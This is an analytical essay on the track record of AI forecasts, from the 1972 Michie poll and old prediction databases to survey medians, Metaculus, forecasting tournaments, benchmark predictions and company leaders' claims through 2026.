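1. Find the question as respondents saw it, along with whatever they had to answer just before it. Check that the headline describes the same milestone.
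2. Note when people answered, which may be a year or two before publication.
3. Ask who could have received an invitation, and whether the people with the best information were among them.
4. Work out the response rate and the widest range it allows. Then ask how strongly opinion would have to affect replying to overturn the result.
5. If there were several groups, compare each group's share of the responses with its share of the invitations.
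6. Look for a second wording of the same question. If the answers are decades apart, use the whole range.
7. Look for an "if". When a date applies only if the event happens, multiply by the probability that it does.
8. Check whether each number is a probability, a year or a guess about what other people will say.
9. Read the quartiles as well as the median, both for the typical respondent's uncertainty and for how far respondents disagree.

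## How long-range predictions of human-level AI have fared

Even a carefully interpreted survey shows only what a group believes, not whether people who make such forecasts tend to be right. Their accuracy is hard to check for human-level AI because most of the predicted dates are still in the future. However, the dates of a few old predictions have passed, and many forecasters have changed their dates at least once. Those changes give some indication of how well the forecasters use evidence.

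### The 1972 poll

The computer scientist Donald Michie published the earliest known poll on when human-level AI would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence, but Michie said little about the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) says the respondents were attending a lecture series at University College London.

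The question was when a computing system would show intelligence "at adult human level". Stuart's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives counts totaling 63 answers.

| Answer | Experts | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 1977 |
| 10 years | 1 | 1982 |
| 20 years | 16 | 1992 |
| 50 years | 20 | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 26 | After 2022 |

The 17 experts who chose 20 years or less were clearly wrong. The 20 who chose 50 years are harder to judge, because with so few options, someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so on a generous reading, their prediction might have been only a few years too early. The other 26 have been right so far.

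Grace (2015) argues from the 1972 poll in *Michie and overoptimism* that the common story of absurdly optimistic early AI researchers is misleading. The median respondent expected human-level AI in 50 years, longer than the 30 to 40 years in almost every survey from then until 2015. Researchers may have been wildly optimistic in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1972 most of those polled were not.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

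In the best-known study of old forecasts, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala reached a harsher conclusion. They used a database that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had compiled by searching the literature back to the 1950s. Of its 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the predictor gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that, and if they gave a range, he used the midpoint. This required some guesswork, as AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out. People who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but the midpoint rule could record their predictions 50 years apart.

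The predicted dates varied widely, often by 50 years or more. About a third were 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert and 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their dates had been about as far ahead as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those that had already failed. They also found little support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

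The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. The study had apparently used a column for whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" instead of, say, a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

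Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by the predictors' actual occupations, and Grace published the result.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, especially the last one, but people close to the field gave earlier dates than outsiders did. A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, found the opposite. AI and robotics experts gave medians in the 2060s, while online readers of an article about a poker-playing program gave 2039. Neither comparison shows who is more accurate.

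The fifteen failures are also weaker evidence of over-optimism than they seem. Until human-level AI arrives, a prediction can fail only by being too early. Someone who said in 1970 that it would take 200 years may turn out to be far more wrong than someone who said 30, but nobody can count the 200-year prediction as a failure yet.

The cluster around 20 years also does not show that predictors ignored evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. Her median will always be 20 years away, and her forecasts will be consistent with each other. The record does count somewhat against her estimate, because at 3.4 per cent a year the chance of going 60 years without human-level AI was only one in eight. But a critic who calls her irrational would have to show that she had received evidence that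 should have changed her estimate.

### Which predictions get recorded

AI Impacts cleaned up the database by removing duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's prediction, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some missing predictions. Together, these changes reduced the database from 95 entries to 65. The median date, by Armstrong's method, stayed at 2030. Predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away. Most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, so this similarity may not mean that people had learned little.

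Removing bad entries can't restore predictions that nobody published. AI Impacts (2015) gives several reasons to expect short timelines to appear in print more often than long ones. People tend to state views that they think will surprise others, and someone who expects AI in ten years is more worried about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. How researchers collect predictions can add to this. Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and an early version of the database recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's. Similarly, if ten people write books about 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, and the others may have no reason to.

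Comparing public statements with surveys of similar people gives a rough measure of this bias. In AI Impacts' seven comparisons, three surveys gave later medians than the statements did, by 7, 11 and 23 years. One gave a median two years earlier, and the other three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts estimates that volunteered predictions are early by less than a decade at the median. Most of the predictions behind that estimate were for dates decades away, so it would be a mistake to add, say, eight years to an employee's forecast of 2028.

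The early record shows the same pattern more strongly. The cleaned database has six public predictions from before 1980, and all of them gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, all six would be shorter only 1.6 per cent of the time. The experts in Michie's poll gave predictions because they were asked to, and nearly three-quarters of them said 50 years or more. The original database listed the whole poll as a single entry, and apparently listed it again by accident under other authors' names. Grace notes that the poll's 63 respondents outnumber all the other predictions in the database until 2005.

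AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concludes that many individual predictions must be wrong by decades, since they contradict each other, but that together they could still be fairly informative. This seems about right. The old predictions are a good reason not to trust any one person's date, but they provide little evidence about whether the middle of the distribution is too early or too late.

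### How the survey medians have moved

A forecast can be informative before its date arrives if the forecaster revises it. Portfolio gives the date by which researchers in each of the four AI Impacts surveys saw a 50 per cent chance of HLMI. The table adds the dates for automating all occupations. Those for the 2016 survey come from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and those for the 2022 survey come from Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues.

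| Survey | HLMI | Years ahead | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The HLMI date hardly moved in the first six years, then came forward by 12 years in the single year when ChatGPT appeared. The date for all occupations initially moved 28 years further into the future. Someone who followed only that question would have concluded in 2022 that researchers were becoming more sceptical.

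Each survey round used a new sample, so the median can move without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 45 per cent of a sample expects HLMI in 2040 and the rest expect it in 2060, which makes the median 2060. If 55 per cent of the next sample expects it in 2040, the median drops to 2040. The 2023 survey expanded from two conferences to six publication venues, so some of that year's large shift could come from the new respondents.

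Surveying the same people again avoids this problem. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey in 2019 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Their combined date for HLMI moved back 14 years, from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, but it is still a useful warning that similar results from different samples can hide a change in the same people's forecasts. A new sample of researchers surveyed in 2019 gave 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that the team calculated for the full 2016 sample.

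The new sample had also answered an easier question, about when machines would do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 49 were still forecasting HLMI, which covers every task. An easier milestone should come sooner, so expectations may have shifted later even though the dates were nearly identical. On narrower questions, however, the 2019 researchers had become more optimistic. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, while the 2016 sample had said 2059.

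Definitions can matter even more when someone compares surveys by different groups. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 164 people at AI conferences when AI systems would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median was 25 years for 90 per cent of tasks and 50 years for 99 per cent. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a table the group has kept updating, lists this survey's date as 2074, which matches the answer for a single system that can do 99 per cent. With the 90 per cent question, the date would be about 2043. A chart could therefore show expert opinion moving either 13 years later or 18 years earlier between 2016 and 2018, depending on which question was used.

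The method of combining answers has a smaller effect. The 2016 survey's forecast is 2061 using AI Impacts' method and 2058 using Zhang and colleagues' method. A shift of two or three years between survey rounds is therefore weak evidence that experts' views changed.

### Named forecasters and Metaculus

Following named people avoids the problem of changing samples. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the forecasts of thirteen people, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself at four points between 2023 and April 2026. The milestone is, roughly, AI being able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

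From 2023 to 2025, most of these people moved their predictions to earlier dates, although Tamay Besiroglu was an exception. During 2025, several moved theirs later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their prediction moved it earlier.

The forecasters' unanimity in 2026 is weaker evidence than it seems. They watch the same models and read one another's work, so their revisions are closer to one observation than to a dozen. People are also more likely to publish a new forecast when they have changed their minds. FutureSearch chose forecasters it believes have the best records, and admits that its definition is a stretch for some of their milestones.

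Readers can also think a forecast has been revised when it hasn't, or overestimate how much it has changed. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster's most likely year was 2027 and her median was 2029. If her median is now 2030, it has moved by one year, but a journalist who compares 2030 with the scenario's title will report a change of three years. The AI Futures Project complained in January 2026 that newspaper articles about its revisions contained substantial errors.

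The Metaculus forecast has moved more than those in any of the surveys. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2020 Metaculus put a general AI system 50 years away. By early 2025, the forecast was about five years away. The predicted date then became about two years later, reaching 2033 in February 2026, before returning to November 2030 by late October 2026. Metaculus participants change over time, so some of the movement may reflect who was forecasting.

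The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 to a fixed panel. Over about nine months, the experts' average answer rose by 0.2 on Silver's ten-level scale and the superforecasters' by 0.39. These modest rises concealed larger moves in both directions. Among all the repeat participants, 74 per cent stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 per cent rose by more than one level and 11 per cent fell by more than one level.

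### When a revision is predictable

A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict whether her next revision will be up or down. If she could, she should revise her forecast now. More precisely, her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2035. She expects that in a year she will raise this to 55 per cent if the next models are impressive and lower it to 30 per cent if they are not. If she thinks the next models have a 40 per cent chance of being impressive, the average of her future forecasts is 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 30 = 40 per cent, which is consistent with her current forecast. If she thinks they have an 80 per cent chance, the average is 50 per cent, and that should already be her forecast.

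The rule applies to the average change, so small moves in one direction can be predictable if a rare, larger move in the other direction balances them. A forecast of 40 per cent can have a nine-in-ten chance of rising to 42 if it has a one-in-ten chance of falling to 22. For the same reason, median dates naturally drift later while AI hasn't arrived. A forecaster who always says "20 years" moves her date a year later every year, and the small chance that AI arrives in any given year balances this. This can justify a slow drift toward later dates, but not a run of revisions toward earlier ones.

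It is hard to tell from one large revision whether someone uses evidence well. A person who moves from 2045 to 2033 after seeing a remarkable new model may be reacting correctly to big news. A long run of revisions in the same direction is more suspicious, because it suggests that the person absorbs only part of each piece of news and catches up later. If a sluggish forecaster like this repeats the direction of the last revision 80 per cent of the time, and a good one 50 per cent of the time, each repeat has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, in favour of sluggishness. The last column starts from a 20 per cent chance that the forecaster is sluggish.

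| Revisions, all in one direction | Chance of this for a good forecaster | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the forecaster is sluggish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 2.6 | 39% |
| 5 | 6% | 6.6 | 62% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 27 | 87% |

The AI Impacts surveys contain three revisions of the HLMI date, all earlier, which would give a ratio of 2.6. But the first moved the date by only two years, and the 49 researchers whom Zhang and colleagues recontacted moved theirs later during that period. Excluding that revision leaves two and a ratio of 1.6, which is weak evidence that published researchers react too slowly. The named forecasters as a group moved earlier, then later, then earlier again, so they show no sign of reacting too slowly. They may instead overreact to each new model, which would also make their revisions predictable, because they would keep having to reverse them. Metaculus's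 shift and return in 2025 and 2026 could be an example. The group's two reversals are too few to distinguish overreaction from a sensible response to mixed news.

FutureSearch states the rule and then adds, about its author's own forecast, "I kind of feel like I know what direction I'm going to update next". By the rule, he should have updated further in April. Lifland's large revision in November went in the direction that author presumably had in mind, which is slight evidence that some forecasters updated too little in the spring.

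Someone who has seen news that other forecasters had not can sometimes predict how they will revise. The researchers who answered AI Impacts in December 2024 would probably give earlier dates now, simply because their answers are old. Past revisions are a poor guide to the size of that change, so it is better to estimate it from the news itself. The HLMI date came forward by five years in the 14 months between the last two surveys, and at that pace it would now be about 2034. The 49 recontacted researchers had been moving their dates later by about four years per year. Extending their trend from 2019 would have given a date of about 2093 by late 2023, but the survey that autumn gave 2047.

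## How short-range forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasts for the next year or two can be checked much sooner than forecasts for 2047. Since 2021, academics, superforecasters, AI enthusiasts, METR's staff and company leaders have all made forecasts about AI whose outcomes are now known. Apart from the company leaders, they mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. It is less clear what this implies for the date of transformative AI.

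### Exam questions and the 2022 tournament

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional superforecasters how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7 per cent by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. The best model solved about 50 per cent. Steinhardt held a second contest for 2023, and the forecasters' predictions were again too low, with experts' predictions lower still.

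Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were good. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the result on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell at the 66th. A well-calibrated forecaster should see results on both sides of the median, as he did. He had already seen one group of forecasters miss badly, which probably helped.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared experts and superforecasters directly in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The rules rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy, but neither group persuaded the other much, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. All participants made their final forecasts before ChatGPT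 was released.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that experts and superforecasters had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages of text. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

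| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups' forecasts were too low, and the superforecasters' were much further off. Each ratio is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI. The four questions aren't independent, because language models improved at exam-style problems faster than expected, which affected all four answers. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be almost enough to decide which group to believe. Treating the four results as a single observation of typical strength gives a ratio of about 2.8. The right number is probably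 a little higher, since someone could have been right about reading comprehension and wrong about olympiad problems.

The experts lost their advantage over the superforecasters on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, experts expected $3.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts were more optimistic about their own technology than the superforecasters were, as one would expect if optimists about a technology tend to specialize in it. That optimism made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have known more, or they may have had the same bias as the climate experts and worked in a field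 that happened to do well.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual was no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Assuming no change would have forecast MATH scores very badly, but the institute says these rules did well overall partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

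### Four hundred enthusiasts forecast 2025

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began asking its readers to forecast the state of AI a year later. The 421 respondents were far from a representative sample. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports that most respondents came through posts on X and a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

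| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
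| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

These benchmark forecasts were much better than the tournament's, although they covered only one year. The near-perfect median for FrontierMath involved some luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2 to 24 per cent. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 per cent too low and those made afterwards were about 10 per cent too high, so the errors partly cancelled out.

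Some people also gave ranges they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result. For each of the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 per cent of the ranges contained the result, averaging 81 per cent. That is excellent calibration, but it is based on only five outcomes. For revenue, only 58 per cent of the ranges contained the result.

An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the revenue error. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, but the true figure for December 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, still more than a third too low. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third of the 421, made the same mistake. She found that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and that her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was little more than half the real figure.

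The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from its own models. Three of these questions resolved, all as "yes", and the median forecasts were 60, 30 and 65 per cent. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent to everything. The least accurate forecast, 30 per cent, was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many forecasters doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help with these, but OpenAI decided within the year that its models had reached that level. These questions were partly about how a company would judge itself, and readers of AI news have no special skill at predicting that.

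### LEAP's early misses and Todd's comparison

LEAP began asking its panel for forecasts in the summer of 2025, so few of its questions have reached their deadlines. But actual outcomes have already passed several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026.

In November and December 2025, the panel answered one of these questions, about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of them by the end of 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

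A reader's comment below the article makes this less dramatic. The test had only fifteen hard problems, so 14 per cent was about two of them and 33 per cent was five. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 beat their combined total by only two. Todd gives a higher score of 53 per cent for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. The forecast was still a large underestimate, but on such a small test a few lucky solutions can raise the score by as much as forecasters would expect in years.

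In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, at the stricter standard of 80 per cent success. The best model at the time had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. According to the institute, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Mythos had already roughly reached the level the panel expected about eight months later.

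In October 2026, Todd compared many such forecasts with what happened. He reports that most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. The largest surprise was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, which could take years, but by October AI had reportedly solved hundreds of other open problems.

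Todd is not a neutral scorer. He has argued since March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, and a finding that everyone else underestimated the pace of progress supports his view. He also joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, so he is scoring a panel he belongs to. To his credit, he publishes his own misses. He gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a famous maths problem by the end of 2027, and he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent for the end of 2026, but the best model had already reached 94 per cent by September. He says he put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and progress stayed on the faster one.

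The timing of Todd's comparison also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. By October, a forecast for December may already have proved too low, because the best benchmark score on record never falls, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline. Todd expected the leading companies to have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 and suspects that this was too optimistic, but he could not yet count it as a miss. A comparison in January 2027 will be fairer, although the forecasts that have already proved too low will still count as misses.

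### Twelve people at METR

A much smaller group did well on a question where it had inside knowledge. In late 2025, a METR staff member who posts as Nikola informally asked colleagues how long METR's 50 per cent time horizon would be by the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68 per cent that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29 per cent that it would pass 32 hours. About half of the group were technical researchers. Nikola thought the group might expect slightly faster progress than METR's staff as a whole.

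The longest published horizon when readers discussed the poll was 2 hours and 42 minutes. By the end of 2026, it would have reached about 10 hours if it kept doubling every seven months, the recent pace, or about 26 hours if it returned to its earlier pace of doubling every four months. The staff therefore expected growth close to the faster pace, and one reader called their forecast "way above-trend".

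In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. If that counts as passing 16 hours, the staff's Brier score on the question is 0.10. Traders on a play-money market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), gave a 22 per cent chance to 16 hours or more, which would score 0.61. The traders had a harder task, because the market's deadline was four months earlier and its price came from October, before the staff poll. The staff's score is still good for an unrepresentative sample.

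METR's staff gave only about a 60 per cent chance that METR would be able to report a comparable figure, because it had too few tasks that take people longer than eight hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the 32-hour question may never be answered. Outsiders could have learned about the shortage of long tasks from METR's papers, but the people trying to build longer tasks were best placed to judge whether they would succeed.

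Even Cotra's January 2026 forecast may have been too low. Her median estimate was that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, after she had joined METR, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, since its statistical range was 5 to 66 hours. She found it more persuasive that the model could at least sometimes complete 14 of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours.

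Cotra's other forecasts from January look more accurate. She expected Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, to reach 169 by the end of the year, and it stood at 167 in September. Using the same information, she was nearly right about this measure of AI progress and far too low on another.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has also been graded by its writers. Todd reports their estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. The scenario has AI replacing a company's best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If that pace held, this would happen between May 2027 and January 2028.

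An average pace can hide large errors in both directions. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Other parts of the scenario must therefore have been further behind than the average suggests. The authors also had to decide how to convert events into a pace and how much weight to give each one. A hostile grader could reach a lower figure from the same events without making a mistake.

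How well a forecast seems to have done also depends on when it is graded. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the original timeline forecast and had expected automating programming to take about three times as long as the other contributors expected. In *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), FutureSearch noted that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2028 to 2029 and that Lifland's was about 2032. It took this as weak evidence that it had been right to expect slower progress. By November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Anyone who chose whom to trust based on the first six months would have picked the forecasters who expected slower progress, and a year later would probably have regretted it.

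### What company leaders said would happen

Public claims by company leaders are harder to score because they rarely come with probabilities. Three well-known claims at least had dates.

| Who and when | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Clear miss |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce | Mostly a miss, though coding agents spread that year |
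| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months | Missed the deadline; true inside Anthropic by November 2026 |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as missed. Todd looked at a wider set of claims and concluded that the leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Both can be right, because the ledger records whether a claim came true on time, while Todd considers how late it was. His rule of reading "six months" as "six to eighteen months" would have moved the deadline for Amodei's 90 per cent to September 2026. Anthropic reported passing that level in November, so the rule came close for one company. It did much worse for the software industry as a whole, which is what most listeners would have thought Amodei meant.

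The hedges also affect the scores. If Altman's "may" meant 30 per cent, his miss gets a Brier score of only 0.09, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 60 per cent about something that then happens gets 0.16. If Musk's "probably" meant 70 per cent, his miss gets 0.49. A leader who never gives a number can claim afterwards to have meant a low one. Some claims can never be marked wrong because they set no deadline, such as Altman's expectation, quoted by the Forecasting Research Institute, of billion-dollar companies with ten employees "pretty soon".

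The ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", and only five of the eleven it tracked had been graded by September. One was a hit and four were misses, but one of the misses was Geoffrey Hinton's old prediction that AI would replace radiologists, which was neither short-range nor made by a company leader. Extreme claims get more attention and fail more often, so a low success rate among the loudest is little evidence about what leaders say in general. Todd mentions a prediction that would have improved the leaders' record. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, formerly the chief executive of Google, was among the few people to predict this year's progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

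A reader can avoid much of this by choosing which claims to check before looking at the outcomes. The AI Digest survey did so, but someone could still quote its results selectively to support opposite conclusions. The Cybench and revenue results alone would suggest that AI enthusiasts are too cautious, while those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern would suggest that they exaggerate.

### From benchmarks to the economy

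Most of the questions on which forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress were about tests rather than changes in society. They have done better on the economy. Todd says that he and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

That success doesn't help much in choosing between forecasters, because nearly all of them share it. If one forecaster expects transformative AI in 2030 and another expects it in 2060, but both gave a 95 per cent chance of a normal economy in 2026, then a normal economy in 2026 gives a likelihood ratio of 1 and favours neither. It is evidence against anyone who expected mass unemployment by this year, but few forecasters did.

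Revenue is the best evidence that faster progress on benchmarks is reaching the economy, because customers pay for what AI does for them. Forecasters underestimated revenue by more than they did most benchmarks. But even $100 billion a year is a very small part of the world economy, and some of the money comes from companies trying out tools they may later drop.

How much the benchmark surprises should change a forecast date depends on what the forecaster thinks will cause the delay. Suppose one forecaster expects to wait six years for AI that can do most remote work and another twelve for companies, laws and physical industries to adapt. If the technology progresses twice as fast as expected, the six years become three, but the total falls only from 18 years to 15. A second forecaster, who expected the technology to take 16 years and the adaptation only two, would move from 18 years to 10.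 Both started with the same date and should have been equally surprised by the tests.

People who agree about benchmarks can also disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's article gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil's timeline is long partly because he doubts that high scores bring AI close to replacing workers, so scores that beat forecasts don't refute his view.

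His doubt has some basis, since benchmarks mostly contain easily checked tasks, at which AI may be improving unusually fast. In 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete half of certain software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided they were easy to check and needed few new ideas. It nevertheless gave just under a 30 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. This was nearly double its author's earlier estimate of 15 per cent, or an increase in the odds by a factor of about 2.4, so he did treat the progress as important evidence.

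### From one year to twenty

Superforecasters have proven their skill only over fairly short periods, far short of twenty years. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This advantage is impressive, but it shrinks as the date moves further off.

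The tournament tested whether people who are accurate in the short run share a view of the distant future. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and the best short-range forecasters had no common long-range view for others to adopt. The result concerns risk rather than dates, and four AI questions are too few to identify the people who understand AI best.

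The AI Digest survey is a closer test, and its result was similar. People who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group scored slightly better, by an amount that chance could easily explain, so the likelihood ratio between the two groups is close to 1. Even a clear difference in accuracy would have been weak evidence, because the five benchmarks partly measure the same general progress.

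A long run of errors in one direction deserves more weight than any one year's scores. Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH in 2022 and 2023, on the tournament's AI questions up to 2025, and on many of LEAP's questions in 2026. A forecaster who has underestimated progress for five years in a row should expect to do so again unless she has changed her method. The AI Digest forecasters are a partial exception and may illustrate a better method. Some of those who explained their forecasts extended recent trends or allowed for the new reasoning models. On Cybench, the benchmark they underestimated most, some ignored the trend and based their forecasts on how hard they expected the test to be.

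### The case for the superforecasters

Superforecasters gave the lowest probabilities on AI in the tournament, and Todd finds them too slow again in 2025 and 2026. Their defenders can reply that four related questions are a poor reason to ignore their views on AI, given their good records on hundreds of others. They matched the experts on the tournament's questions as a whole and were less wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Doubting that new technology will arrive on schedule is usually a good habit. It failed on AI, but forecasters who abandon it for that reason will do worse on the next technology that disappoints.

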